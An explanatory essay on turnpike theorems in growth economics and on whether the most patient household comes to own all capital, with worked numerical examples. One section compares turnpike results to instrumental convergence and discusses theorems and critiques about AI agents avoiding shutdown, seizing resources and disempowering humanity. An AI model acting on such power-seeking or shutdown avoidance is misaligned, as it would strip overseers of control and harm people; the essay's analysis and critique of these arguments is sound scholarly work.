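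Ramsey worked out what an economy at rest must look like, but he did not show that an economy would ever come to rest. He argued in a footnote that saving by some families could not keep matching borrowing by others "except by an extraordinary accident". That is a reason to think no other state of rest exists. But as Mitra and Sorger point out, his argument covers only constant paths of consumption and wealth, so it does not rule out an economy that fluctuates for ever. They proved in 2013, for a version without borrowing, that the economy reaches a constant path from any starting point.

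## Turnpike theorems and why long plans agree whatever their final goal, 1945 to 1986

Ramsey's nation lasts for ever, so its plan has no final date. Suppose instead that a planner must hand over a particular stock of capital on a fixed date. One planner might have to hand over steelworks and another ships. From the late 1950s, economists proved that, under certain conditions, the two planners should do almost the same thing for almost all of a long enough plan.

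Robert Dorfman, Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow named the shared path the turnpike, an American word for a toll road, in *Linear Programming and Economic Analysis* (1958). A driver going a long way does best to join the turnpike, even if it adds a few miles at either end, while one going only to the next village stays on the side roads.

### Von Neumann's fastest growth

The mathematician John von Neumann published the growth model behind these theorems in German in 1937, and an English translation appeared in 1945. His economy has several goods and a list of processes, each of which turns fixed amounts of some goods into fixed amounts of others over one period. Labour and consumption do not appear separately, so the food that workers eat is another input. He asked how fast all the stocks could grow if they stayed in the same proportions.

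Here is an invented farm economy with three yearly processes:

| Process | Uses | Produces |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed farming | 1 cattle, 1 grain | 1.1 cattle, 1.1 grain |
| Ranching | 1 cattle, 1 grain | 2 cattle |
| Arable farming | 1 cattle, 1 grain | 2 grain |

Mixed farming makes both stocks grow by 10% a year. Ranching and arable farming, when done in equal amounts, only replace what they use up, so 10% is the fastest balanced growth possible in this economy.

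Von Neumann also proved that if farmers pay interest at the economy's growth rate, there are prices at which the processes on the fastest path break even and no process makes a profit. Equal prices for cattle and grain meet these conditions here. A farmer who borrows inputs worth 2 must repay 2.2. Mixed farming produces exactly that much, while ranching and arable farming produce only 2 and so make a loss.

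Now suppose two planners each start with 100 cattle and 100 units of grain and plan for 20 years. The first wants as many cattle as possible at the end, and the second wants as much grain as possible. Both should practise mixed farming for the first 19 years. In the last year, the first should switch to ranching, ending with about 1,220 cattle, and the second should switch to arable farming. If either specialised in the first year, they would run out of one of the two inputs and have to stop.

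### Radner's value-loss argument

*Classical Turnpike Theory and the Economics of Forestry* (Khan and Piazza, 2009) traces the theorem to a memorandum that Samuelson wrote for the RAND Corporation in 1949. The proof in the 1958 book was not quite complete and covered only two goods and plans that stay near the turnpike. In 1961 Roy Radner proved a much more general version with a short argument that later writers adapted many times.

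His theorem needs the following assumptions:

- The technology never changes.
- The planner starts with some of every good and cares only about the final stock, of which she wants as much as possible in fixed proportions.
- Only one mix of processes breaks even at von Neumann's prices, and every other mix makes a loss.

Radner proved that for any given distance from the best mix, there is a limit on how many periods the best plan can spend farther away than that, and the limit is the same however long the plan lasts.

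The proof compares two limits on the final stock. Let g be the growth factor on the turnpike (1.1 in the farm economy), T the length of the plan, and τ the number of periods it spends away from the turnpike. The planner could throw away whatever she has too much of and follow the turnpike from the start. The best plan must do at least as well, so it yields a final stock of at least a × gᵀ, where a depends on her starting stock and her final goal.

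The other limit comes from prices. At von Neumann's prices, the value of the whole stock can never grow by more than the factor g in one period. In a period away from the turnpike it grows by at most δg, where δ is some fixed number below one. The final result is therefore at most b × δ^τ × gᵀ, where b depends on the value of the initial stock. Putting the two limits together gives

δ^τ ≥ a/b

The planner loses at least a minimum fraction of everything she owns in each period she spends away from the turnpike. After a certain number of these losses, she would have done better to follow the turnpike throughout, and that number does not depend on the length of the plan.

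In the farm economy, a year counts as away from the turnpike if the planner puts at least half of her stock into ranching or arable farming. The value of the stock then grows by at most 5% that year instead of 10%. Mixed farming throughout would give the first planner 100 × 1.1ᵀ cattle after T years, so her best plan must give her at least that many. Her initial stock is worth 200 and can grow to at most 200 × 1.1ᵀ, so the years of slower growth can reduce the final value by at most half. Her best plan can therefore include no more than 14 such years, whether it lasts for 20 years or 2,000. This is a crude limit, since the plan has only one such year.

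McKenzie (1963), in *Turnpike Theorems for a Generalized Leontief Model*, extended Radner's result to economies in which several mixes of processes break even. A planner loses nothing by moving among these mixes, so the argument proves only that long plans stay near the set of them. Whether the plans also approach a single path depends on how the economy behaves inside that set.

Jinkichi Tsukui applied the turnpike theorem to Japanese input-output data in 1968, and the Japanese government used the resulting model for planning.

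### Two planners who consume along the way

The farm planners care only about the last day, but most people also want to consume before then, as do the two planners in the next example. Capital k produces output k^α, with α = 1/3, and wears out completely in one period. Both planners have log utility and a β of 0.97. They differ only in how they value the capital left at the end. The first gives it no weight, and the second adds 10 times its logarithm to her total utility.

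In the last period, a planner who gives final capital weight w and saves a share s of output gets ln(1 − s) + βw ln s, leaving out terms she cannot affect. This is largest when s = βw/(1 + βw). The first planner therefore saves nothing, and the second saves 9.7/10.7, or 91%.

The earlier saving rates follow from the Euler equation. Since capital wears out completely, the return factor 1 + r is just the extra output from one more unit of capital, αk^(α−1). If sₙ is the share saved n periods before the end, the equation reduces to

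sₙ/(1 − sₙ) = αβ/(1 − sₙ₋₁)

Working backwards from the last period gives these saving rates:

| Periods before the end | Final capital has weight 0 | Final capital has weight 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 90.7% |
| 2 | 24.4% | 77.6% |
| 5 | 32.1% | 36.7% |
| 10 | 32.3% | 32.3% |

Both columns approach αβ, or 32.3%. Once they are close to it, each further step back in time cuts the difference between them to about a third. If the two planners begin a 20-period plan with the same capital, the second has only about 5% more than the first when five periods remain. In those last five periods, the second builds her capital to about four times its long-run level, and the first runs hers down to zero.

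The starting point also soon stops mattering. A planner who starts with a tenth of the long-run level of capital and saves 32.3% of output each period reaches 46% of that level after one period and 92% after three.

According to Khan and Piazza, McKenzie's *Turnpike Theory* (1976) broadened the subject to cover all such problems. Plans that start alike and end differently, like those in the table, stay close together in the early periods. Plans that differ at both ends come together in the middle. Plans that never end come together eventually, whatever their starting points. Some later economists used the word "turnpike" only for this last kind of agreement, including in economies with many households.

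Khan and Piazza proved that, under certain conditions, long plans for a forest converge in their middle years when the mix of tree ages is fixed in advance at both the start and the end. A forester with enough time should spend most of it near the mix that gives the largest sustainable yield of timber, even if he must return the forest with the same mix of ages it had at the start.

McKenzie still relied on value losses, but his proofs did not require the economy to have a best balanced path. This is useful because technology changes. Keeler (1970), in *A Twisted Turnpike*, had already studied how much of the theory survives when production possibilities vary over time, and found that, under a technical condition, the prices that support different efficient plans converge. McKenzie's model has no uncertainty, so all changes are known in advance.

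### Why the planner has to be patient

Radner's argument also works for a planner who consumes along the way and does not discount, with wellbeing in place of market value. The planner gives up a certain amount of wellbeing once to reach the turnpike, and loses at least some minimum amount in every period spent away from it. Staying away long enough must therefore reduce wellbeing by more than the move would.

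Discounting weakens this argument because distant losses count for less. Suppose a planner would lose 10 units of wellbeing now by moving to the turnpike, and 1 unit a period by staying away. Her total discounted loss from staying away for ever is 1 + β + β² + …, or 1/(1 − β). This is 100 units if β is 0.99, so she should move, but only 2 if β is 0.5, so she may never find the move worthwhile. In 1976 José Scheinkman, and separately David Cass and Karl Shell, proved turnpike theorems for discounting planners with many kinds of capital, but only for β close enough to one.

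With a single kind of capital and diminishing returns, plans converge even when the planners are impatient. The two planners in the table would come to agree at any β despite their different final goals, but the saving rate they agree on depends on β. If both had a β of 0.5, they would save about 17% of output for most of the plan and hold little more than a third as much capital as they would with a β of 0.97. Planners who differ in β have different turnpikes, so a longer plan would not bring them together.

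Boldrin and Montrucchio (1986), in *On the indeterminacy of capital accumulation paths*, showed that convergence can fail when β is low. For any smooth rule that determines next period's capital from this period's, they showed how to construct an economy, with ordinary diminishing returns and a low enough β, in which following that rule is the best plan.

One such rule is k′ = 4k(1 − k), where k is capital as a share of the largest possible amount and k′ is its value one period later. If one economy starts at 30.0% and another at 30.1%, after ten periods the first has 4% and the second has 62%. The rule is chaotic, meaning that tiny differences at the start grow until the two paths are unrelated, even though neither planner is making a mistake.

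Boldrin and Montrucchio proved that an economy need not settle down just because its planner chooses the best plan. They did not show that impatience normally causes chaos, because they built each economy to fit the rule they had chosen, and a different economy with the same β may settle down. β also depends on how long a period is. If each period lasts 25 years, a ρ of 3% a year gives a β of only 0.48.

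### A comparison with instrumental convergence

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals would pursue many of the same intermediate goals, such as acquiring resources. The Arbital entry *Instrumental convergence* describes it as the observation that widely different goals can lead to very similar strategies. People use the thesis mainly to argue that advanced AI systems would seek power. No one writing about turnpike theorems or instrumental convergence seems to have connected the two, so the comparison that follows is only an analogy.

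The resemblance is close for an agent that cares only about the distant future. The cattle planner and the grain planner have different goals, but they accumulate the same stocks for 19 years because a balanced farm is the quickest way to either goal. Patience may have a similar effect in both cases. Alexander Turner and colleagues, who in 2021 proved some of the best-known theorems about power-seeking, conjectured that agents with a β close to one would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

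But the planner is alone in the farm economy. She owns everything and increases it by producing more, so the theorem gives no reason to expect her to take anything from other people. If she had rivals, she might need to arm herself or use her capital before they seized it, and her best plan could be quite different. She also knows the technology, including any future changes, whereas a real agent may not know which resources its goal will require.

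The planners in the table differ only in what they want on the last day. If they also wanted different goods along the way, they could have different turnpikes, and their plans might never converge. Once they reach the turnpike, they stop accumulating capital and consume about two thirds of output every period. In the middle of a long plan, the planner who badly wants final capital has hardly more capital than the one who wants none at the end.

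The philosopher David Thorstad has criticised arguments that go from instrumental convergence to catastrophe. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that such arguments tend to run together:

- Goal Realization: certain things, such as money or power, would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
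- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: they would pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank for it even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. He thinks the argument for catastrophe needs the third claim, and that the argument's defenders have mostly supported the first two.

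Turner and colleagues consider an agent that gets a reward for each state it visits. They rearrange the rewards among the states and count how often each choice is best. A choice that leaves more options open is best at least as often as one that leaves fewer. So if shutdown is a single state that the agent can never leave, avoiding it is best under most rearrangements.

Thorstad replies that an agent acts on the rewards it has. If it values shutdown at 3 and nothing else above 2, it will choose shutdown, whatever it would have done if its rewards had been arranged differently. He also imagines replacing shutdown with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep for ever. By the same counting argument, most agents should now go to Dreamland and stay there, which would make the danger easy to remove. But if a sophisticated agent would see that the sheep-counting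 states are much alike, the number of states was a poor guide to its behaviour.

This seems a good objection to counting rearrangements. Radner's theorem avoids it because it does not involve counting goals. It holds for every final goal of the kind he allowed and describes what the best plan does, so within his model it supports something like Goal Pursuit. It does not support Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, because the model contains nobody to disempower.

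An earlier model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares comes closer to including other people. As Thorstad (2024) describes it in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, an agent moves resources among regions of the universe over a finite number of periods. The agent is willing to drain any region it does not care about, and prefers to do so if the resources would serve its goals better elsewhere. Thorstad objects that the result is about how an agent trades one region against another. An agent that cared enough about the people in a region would leave it alone.

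The argument then depends on whether AI systems would care enough, and Thorstad's evidence for this is weaker. He told the language model GPT-4o to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would give every living human a tumour to speed up the research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. That is some evidence that the model understands what people object to, but much weaker evidence about what a system would do if it were pursuing a goal of its own over a long period.

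## Becker's proof that the most patient household owns all capital, 1980 to 2013

Ramsey's division of society relied on an upper limit, Bliss, and a lower limit, subsistence. Becker (1980), in *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium*, dropped both and instead assumed that households cannot borrow. In his steady state, the most patient household owns all the capital and the others live on their wages.

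Becker's economy has one good, which people can either consume or use as capital. A fixed number of households live forever, do the same amount of work and earn the same wage. They correctly foresee all future wages and interest rates. One household has a higher β than the others. Any household may save, but its wealth cannot fall below zero.

### Why only one household can hold capital

The ban on borrowing changes the Euler equation slightly. A household with savings can move consumption in either direction, so for it the equation holds exactly. A household without savings can move consumption to later years by starting to save, but it cannot bring consumption forward. It will stay at zero wealth as long as saving is not worthwhile:

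u′(c₁) ≥ β(1 + r) u′(c₂)

In a steady state c₁ equals c₂, so the two marginal utilities cancel, leaving β(1 + r) ≤ 1, which is the same as r ≤ ρ. This must hold for every household, and r must equal ρ for any household that owns capital.

If r were above the lowest ρ, the most patient household would keep saving, so the economy would not be at rest. If r were below the lowest ρ, it would be below everybody's, so no household would keep any wealth and the economy would have no capital. But the first few machines in an economy without any would earn an enormous return, so r could not be low. Therefore r must equal the lowest ρ.

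Every other household then has a ρ above r, so it holds no capital and consumes its wage. Only the most patient household is willing to hold capital, so it owns all of it. This argument does not depend on the households' initial wealth or utility functions. If two households tied for most patient, the argument would not determine how they divide the capital, because each would be content to keep whatever it had.

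### What the owner of all the capital earns

Suppose the lowest ρ is 2%, capital depreciates at 5% a year, and payments to capital are always a third of output before depreciation. The interest rate settles at 2%. Firms must also cover depreciation, so they pay 7% of the capital's value each year. Since this payment is a third of output, the capital is worth about 4.8 years of output.

Out of every 100 units of output, 66.7 go to wages and 33.3 go to the household that owns all the capital. Replacing worn-out machines takes 23.8 of the owner's share, which leaves a return of 9.5. With 1,000 households, that is about 143 times a worker's wage, but it is only 12.5% of the economy's net income of 76.2. The other 87.5% goes to labour.

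A more patient owner accumulates more capital but receives a smaller share of income:

| Lowest ρ | Capital, in years of output | Owner's return, as a share of net income | Wages (2% case = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.6 | 7.7% | 108 |
| 2% | 4.8 | 12.5% | 100 |
| 4% | 3.7 | 18.2% | 88 |

The owner's share falls because lowering ρ from 2% to 1% halves the interest rate but comes nowhere near doubling the amount of capital. Wages rise because each worker has more machines to work with.

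The less patient households can therefore lose all their capital without becoming much poorer. If everyone starts with a ρ of 4% and an equal share of the capital, and one household's ρ then drops to 2%, that household owns all the capital in the new steady state. But wages are 13% higher than before, so the others consume only about 7% less than they used to, and they also get to consume their capital along the way. These figures assume that capital's share of income stays at a third, which it might not if machines could easily replace workers.

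### What happens when households can borrow

Truman Bewley reached a much harsher result for impatient households in *An integration of equilibrium theory and turnpike theory* (1982). His economy also has a finite number of immortal consumers, but its markets are complete. A household can sell all its future wages in advance, and its only limit is that the present value of everything it ever consumes cannot exceed its initial wealth plus the present value of those wages.

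The Euler equation now holds exactly for everybody in every year. With log utility, the interest rate again cancels when we compare two households. If one has a ρ of 2% and the other a ρ of 4%, the second household's consumption falls relative to the first's by about 1.9% a year and halves about every 36 years. Since the economy can produce only so much, the second household's consumption must go to zero. (Bewley concluded that it reaches zero at some definite date, but that requires the first crumb of consumption to add only a finite amount of wellbeing per unit. With log utility, consumption gets ever closer to zero without reaching it.)

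Becker, Borissov and Dubey (2015), in *Ramsey Equilibrium with Liberal Borrowing*, connected the two results by letting households borrow against their wages for the next N periods. In the steady state, every household except the most patient borrows as much as it can. If each period is a year, w is a household's yearly wage, and β and ρ belong to the most patient household, the most that the others can owe is

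w(β + β² + … + βᴺ) = w(1 − βᴺ)/ρ

The interest rate is ρ, so they pay w(1 − βᴺ) a year in interest and have wβᴺ left to consume. With N = 0 they consume their whole wage, as in the 1980 model. As N grows, their consumption approaches zero, its level in Bewley's model.

In the example with a lowest ρ of 2%, and with so many households that the owner's own wage hardly matters, this gives:

| Years of future wages a household can borrow against | Debt, in years of wages | Consumption, as a share of the wage | Owner's share of all consumption |
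|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 12.5% |
| 10 | 9 | 82% | 28% |
| 35 | 25 | 50% | 56% |
| 100 | 43 | 14% | 88% |
| No limit | 50 | 0% | 100% |

Capital, output and total consumption are the same in every row, because the interest rate always settles at the lowest ρ. Easier credit changes only who consumes. Becker and colleagues take this as support for Fisher's view that lending moves wealth from impatient people to patient ones. They add that total consumption could also fall if inequality caused unrest that made everybody less patient.

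The borrowers in the lower rows agreed to this, since they consumed more than their wages in earlier years. But in a human family, one generation would enjoy the spending and later ones would repay it. In most countries children cannot inherit debts greater than the value of the estate, so a lender would be unlikely to accept wages a century away as security. A single working life could probably extend only to about the 35-year row. Bewley's result may better describe an indebted state, whose future taxpayers do inherit its debts.

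### Cycles and counterexamples

The 1980 paper described an economy already at rest. It left open whether an economy that starts somewhere else would ever get there.

In 1987, Becker and the mathematician Ciprian Foias proved that if the total capital stock settles, it settles at the level of Becker's steady state, and from some date on only the most patient household owns any capital. Economists in this field call this ownership pattern the turnpike property. Becker and Foias also proved that the capital stock does settle if capital's total income rises whenever the amount of capital does. An economy in which capital always receives a third of output meets this condition, because more capital produces more output.

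The condition fails if extra machines reduce the return so much that all the machines together earn less than before. Becker and Foias built an example of this kind in which the economy never settles. Becker and colleagues built a similar one, with two households that can borrow against two periods of wages. It alternates for ever between two positions:

| | Period A | Period B |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | 0.94 | 1.13 |
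| Output | 9.50 | 10.06 |
| Paid to capital | 7.50 | 0.56 |
| Paid in wages | 2.00 | 9.50 |
| Patient household's consumption | 8.13 | 7.94 |
| Other household's consumption | 0.25 | 1.19 |

There is 20% more capital in period B than in period A, yet it earns less than a tenth as much. A unit saved for use in period A returns 8 units, and a unit saved for use in period B returns half a unit. Saving more for the high-return periods would even out the cycle, but the patient household does not do this because its EIS is only about 0.017. With a β of 0.5, its Euler equation requires its marginal utility to be four times as high in period B as in period A, although its consumption is only 2% lower. If the other household has log utility, its β can be no higher than about 0.026.

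These values are less strange if each period is long. With a ρ of 2% a year, a β of 0.5 corresponds to a period of 35 years. The two returns are then about 6% and −2% a year, and the other household's ρ is at least 11%. But the EIS is still far below the one half or one of the earlier examples, and savers would have to fix their plans for 35 years at a time. The example proves that convergence can fail, but it gives little reason to expect such cycles in practice.

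It also leaves Ramsey's claim about ownership intact, because the patient household owns all the capital in both periods. A counterexample that Michael Stern devised in 1998 is more serious. Becker (2006), in *Equilibrium Dynamics with Many Agents*, reports it as a case where the turnpike property itself fails. In such an economy, the less patient households never stop owning capital for good, because at least one of them repeatedly goes back to holding some.

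Later work narrowed down when this can happen. In 2014 Becker, Ram Sewak Dubey and Tapan Mitra replaced the condition on capital's income with a weaker one. The new condition requires that the most any household could earn (its own wage plus the income from all the capital) rise with the capital stock. Higher wages can then make up for a fall in capital's income.

Other results depend on timing. Becker and colleagues cite an unpublished proof by Kirill Borissov that the economy converges if firms pay wages at the start of each period. Borissov and Dubey also proved convergence when households can borrow against the next period's wage, but if they can borrow against two periods of wages, the cycle in the table becomes possible. These details have little to do with patience, which suggests that the failures to converge come from dividing time into periods.

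### Mitra and Sorger's proof in continuous time

Ramsey wrote his model in continuous time, where households adjust their saving at every moment. Mitra and Sorger returned to that version in 2013 and proved convergence with borrowing still banned. They needed no special condition on capital's income, and they also proved that the most patient household owns all the capital after some finite time.

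The reason cycles disappear is easiest to see when the most patient household already owns everything, because its income then depends only on the capital stock. Suppose capital rises through its long-run level and later falls back through it. The household consumes less than its income at the first crossing, when capital is growing, and more than its income at the second, when capital is shrinking. Its income is the same at both crossings, so its consumption must be higher at the second. But while capital is above its long-run level, r is below the household's ρ, and by the Euler equation its consumption falls the whole time, so no such path can exist. Nor can capital cycle entirely above or entirely below its long-run level, since the household's consumption would then fall for ever or rise for ever.

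The argument fails in discrete time because capital can jump over its long-run level. In the table that level is about 1, and capital moves from 0.94 to 1.13 and back. Mitra and Sorger also had to deal with the earlier stage, in which several households own capital at once.

The less patient households run out of capital in finite time because they have wages to fall back on. Take a household with log utility, a ρ of 4% and a steady wage, in an economy where r has settled at 2%. As long as it has any wealth, its consumption falls by 2% a year. It starts out consuming more than its wage, so its consumption falls to the wage in finite time. On the best plan, its wealth runs out at that moment, because any wealth left over could have paid for more consumption earlier.

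If its wealth at the start is W years of wages, and x is its initial consumption as a multiple of its wage, adding up its spending gives

W = 25(x − 1)²/x

and the money lasts for ln(x)/0.02 years. A household with five years' wages in the bank starts by consuming 1.56 times its wage and has nothing left after 22 years. With fifty years' wages it starts at 3.7 times its wage and lasts 66 years, so ten times the wealth delays the end by a factor of only three.

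The savers in the example with discount rates of 1% and 3% never ran out of capital because they had nothing else to live on, whereas a household with wages can bear to own nothing. The takeover would take longer than these figures suggest if r began above 4%, since the less patient household would at first get richer. Mitra and Sorger also assumed a fixed set of households, while in Bouché and Pakhnin's model new households keep arriving with no capital.

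## Economic conditions that stop the most patient from owning everything, 1968 to 2025

Becker's argument needs every household to have a constant ρ, a predictable wage and descendants exactly like itself. It also needs a fixed set of households, none of which considers its own effect on the interest rate. Since the 1960s, economists have dropped each of these assumptions in turn. In most cases the less patient then keep some capital, but the amount varies widely.

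### Patience that changes with wealth

In Becker's steady state, r can equal only one household's ρ, so only that household holds capital. In 1968 Hirofumi Uzawa proposed that ρ might depend on how much a person consumes. If it does, several households can reach ρ = r, each at a different level of consumption.

Epstein (1987), in *A Simple Dynamic General Equilibrium Model*, modelled an economy with many households, assuming that people grow less patient as they consume more. The economy's steady state does not depend on who started out rich. People who are more patient at any given level of consumption own more capital, but they do not own all of it.

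Suppose half of all families have a ρ of 3% when they consume only their wages, and the other half have a ρ of 3.5%. For both, ρ rises by two percentage points for each extra year's wage they consume. As before, capital earns a third of output and depreciates by 5% a year. The interest rate then settles at about 3.7%. The more patient families consume 1.34 times their wage and own 9.2 years of wages. The others consume 1.09 times their wage and own 2.4 years of wages. The more patient half therefore owns about 80% of the capital instead of all of it.

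This position is stable because ρ rises with consumption. If a family consumes more than its steady amount, its ρ exceeds r, so it chooses to reduce its consumption over time. If ρ fell as consumption rose, a family that became slightly richer would become more patient, save more and get richer still.

Epstein proved stability only for economies that start near the steady state. He said that Stokey and Lucas, in *Optimal growth with many consumers* (1984), had proved it only for two people exchanging a single good that neither can store.

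Is it plausible that people become less patient as they get richer? Epstein admitted that nobody had yet tested the assumption, and gave three arguments for it:

- Without it, the steady state may be unstable. Epstein could find no other justification in the earlier papers, and it is a reason to want the assumption to be true rather than evidence that it is.
- Someone who expects to consume more in the future should give more weight to consumption today. But this intuition may only reflect diminishing marginal utility, which the Euler equation already takes into account.
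- The assumption follows if people would rather have one good year and one bad year, in either order, than toss a coin for two good years or two bad ones.

The coin toss is the best of these, since many people probably have that preference. But the result depends on how steeply ρ rises, which the coin toss does not show. In the example, if ρ rose by only one point for each extra year's wage consumed, the less patient families would own nothing. If it rose by two points, a family consuming ten times its wage would have a ρ of about 21%, which is hard to believe of the rich.

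Andolfatto and Redekop (1998) make a similar complaint in *Heterogeneous time preference and the distribution of wealth*. They see no tendency for people to accumulate less wealth as they grow richer. They also point out that if everyone had the same preferences of this kind, everyone would end up with the same wealth.

Fisher believed that poverty makes people impatient. In 1997 Gary Becker (not the Becker of the 1980 proof) and Casey Mulligan suggested one way this could happen. In their model, people can spend money to become more patient, but only once, at the start of life, and the rich can afford to spend more.

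Hayashi extended the idea to households that can invest in patience at any time, mainly through education. Each household has a stock of "patience capital" that lowers its ρ and wears away if the household stops investing in it. In principle, households that start out different could all invest until their ρ equals r and then coexist.

In practice they almost never would. Hayashi found that for each combination of patience and wealth above a certain border, the household invests in patience, saves more and grows richer without limit. Below the border it stops investing, becomes less patient and runs down its wealth, until its consumption approaches zero. Only a household that starts exactly on the border reaches the steady state. (For some values of the parameters, a household may instead swing back and forth across the border, more widely each time.)

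This affects both whether any family ends up owning everything and which family does. The more capital a family has, the less patience it needs, so a large enough fortune makes up for a lack of patience. The effects of redistributing capital might not last, since governments cannot redistribute patience.

Hayashi proved these results for a fixed interest rate, and for three or more households when the interest rate falls only slightly as capital accumulates. It is unclear what happens when the rate falls a lot, because a lower rate makes it harder to stay in the upper class but also makes patience cheaper to acquire relative to physical capital.

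In *Economic Growth and Property Rights on Natural Resources*, Borissov and Pakhnin (2016) also consider unrest that makes everyone less patient at once. Such unrest does not help the less patient keep capital, because Becker's argument still applies to the most patient household as long as it remains the most patient.

### Wages that nobody can insure

Becker's households know all their future wages. If wages are uncertain, consumption varies from year to year, and the marginal utilities no longer cancel out of the Euler equation. In S. Rao Aiyagari's 1994 model, which became the standard treatment, people cannot insure against a fall in their wages, so they build up savings instead.

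A household with no wealth now leaves its savings at zero only if

u′(c₁) ≥ β(1 + r) × average of u′(c₂)

where the average is over everything that might happen next year. Take a household with log utility whose wage each year is either 1.5 or 0.5, with equal chances. In a good year it could consume 1.5, where one more unit adds 1/1.5, or 0.67. If it saves nothing, an extra unit next year will add either 0.67 or 2, which averages 1.33. Saving a little is therefore worthwhile whenever β(1 + r) is above one half. At an interest rate of 2%, this holds for any household with a ρ below about 104%.

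Smaller risks have a smaller effect. If the wage is always either 10% above or 10% below average, the household saves in good years as long as its ρ is below about 13%. This is still far above the 2% at which savers stopped accumulating in Becker's economy.

The amounts are modest, though. In the riskier case, a household with a ρ of 10% that looks only one year ahead saves about 30% of an average year's wage in a good year and spends it when a bad year comes. More patient households hold larger buffers.

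Risk also limits how much the most patient households will own. If the interest rate r stayed equal to their discount rate ρ, risk would give them a reason to keep saving forever. The extra capital pushes r below the lowest ρ. At that interest rate, even the most patient household starts to spend its fortune once it is large relative to its wage, because a bad year is then little threat.

According to *An Impossibility Theorem for Wealth in Heterogeneous-agent Models with Limited Heterogeneity* (2018), buffer saving cannot explain very large fortunes. In models where people live forever, have a constant β and can hold only a risk-free asset, the top of the wealth distribution has the same shape as the top of the income distribution. One way to get larger fortunes is to let people differ in β. In a simple model of that type, wealth has a Pareto tail if and only if some people are more patient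 than others. A Pareto tail means that very large fortunes become rarer only gradually as their size increases.

In these models, uninsured risk keeps the less patient from owning nothing, but wealth can still be heavily concentrated among the patient.

### Heirs who are less patient

Andolfatto and Redekop replaced Becker's immortal households with people who die. In their model, each person has a yearly chance d of dying and leaves everything to one descendant, whose β is drawn at random, independently of the parent's.

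People in this model do not care about their heirs. They leave money only because they die before they have spent it. At a constant interest rate, a person accumulates if

β(1 − d)(1 + r) ≥ 1

and otherwise runs down any capital she has. With a 2% yearly chance of death and an interest rate of 5%, someone with a ρ below about 2.9% accumulates. If she lives long enough, she stops working and lives on her investments. A less patient person who lives long enough ends up with only his wages.

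At given wages and interest rates, the economy approaches the same distribution of wealth whatever distribution it starts with. Patient people are richer on average, but an impatient person may be rich for a while because his mother was patient. Andolfatto and Redekop believe they could reproduce any distribution of wealth just by adjusting how patience varies in the population. A good fit to the data would therefore be weak evidence for their model.

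The result depends heavily on how often children share their parents' level of patience. Suppose a tenth of people are patient and spend 1% of their wealth a year, while everyone else spends 3%. All earn the same return and have no wages. Each year, one person in thirty dies and leaves everything to one heir. Some heirs copy their parent's level of patience, and the rest have a one in ten chance of being patient.

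Let P be the patient people's share of all wealth, and s the proportion of wealth that passes each year to heirs who do not copy their parents. The patient gain 2% × P(1 − P) a year by saving more, and lose s × (P − 0.1) through their heirs. In the long run these are equal:

0.02 × P(1 − P) = s × (P − 0.1)

| Proportion of heirs who copy their parent's patience | Long-run share of wealth owned by the patient tenth |
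|---|---|
| None | 19% |
| Half | 38% |
| 90% | 85% |
| 99% | 98.5% |
| All | 100% |

The patient tenth thus own anything from a fifth of the wealth to nearly all of it, even though the difference in saving is the same in every case. The fate of a single fortune also depends heavily on whether heirs are as patient as their parents. A patient group needed 230 years to go from 1% of the wealth to half, or about eight generations, a founder and seven heirs. The chance that all seven heirs are patient is one in ten million if patience is random in each generation, and about one in two if 90% of heirs copy their parents.

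### Newcomers without capital

In Bouché and Pakhnin's model, new households keep arriving without capital, and existing households do not provide for them. The step in Becker's argument where r falls to the lowest ρ therefore no longer holds. If the population grows, capital must grow at the same rate to keep the amount per head constant. Since newcomers bring none, existing owners must keep getting richer, and by the Euler equation this happens only if r stays above their ρ. Other households can then hold capital too, provided their ρ is also below r.

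A version with log utility shows how far this goes. Let w be the yearly wage, k a household's capital and n the rate of population growth. A household that saves spends the share ρ of its total wealth, which is its capital plus the present value of its future wages, w/r. Its capital therefore grows by (r − ρ)(k + w/r) a year. To keep average capital in its group constant despite the newcomers, this must equal nk on average, which gives

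k = w(r − ρ) / (r(ρ + n − r))

The average is positive and finite only if r is between ρ and ρ + n. So r must be less than the lowest ρ plus n, and households whose ρ is at least n above the lowest own nothing.

Suppose a tenth of households have a ρ of 2% and the rest a ρ of 3%, with capital earning a third of output and depreciating by 5% a year. If the population grows by 1% a year, r settles at about 2.6%, and the patient tenth own all the capital. If it grows by 2%, r settles at about 3.1%, and the patient tenth own about two thirds of the capital while the others own the rest.

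Bouché and Pakhnin prove that when capital and labour are substitutes and the elasticity of intertemporal substitution is constant, the economy has exactly one steady state in per-capita terms. In that steady state, less patient households may own no capital (the Ramsey kind) or own some. They also find that public debt, a tax on wages or a subsidy to capital can move the economy from the first kind to the second. Public debt probably does this because savers have to hold government bonds as well as capital, and they will do so only at a higher interest rate.

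This argument depends on newcomers arriving with nothing, so it would not apply if parents left their children as much capital as everybody else had. It fits immigrants and people without an inheritance much better than it fits the heirs of rich families.

### Owners who know that they move the interest rate

Becker assumed that each household takes the interest rate as given. That is reasonable for one household among millions, but his conclusion is that a single household owns all the capital. Sorger (2002), in *On the long-run distribution of capital in the Ramsey model*, showed that if households know their saving affects the return on capital, all of them may own some in the long run. (He found that a progressive income tax can have the same effect.)

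A large owner has a reason to hold back. One more machine earns r, but it also slightly lowers the return on every machine the owner already has. If capital always earns a third of output, 1% more capital lowers the payment for each unit, which is r plus 5% for depreciation, by two thirds of 1%. A household that owns the share S of all capital therefore stops accumulating when

r − S × ⅔ × (r + 5%) = ρ

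(This leaves out the effect on the household's own wage, which is tiny if there are many households.)

Suppose one household in 1,000 has a ρ of 2% and the others have a ρ of 4%. If the patient household owned everything, it would stop accumulating while r was still 16%. But at that interest rate the others would want to save, and they would continue until r was close to 4%. The formula then gives the patient household one third of the capital and the other 999 the remaining two thirds.

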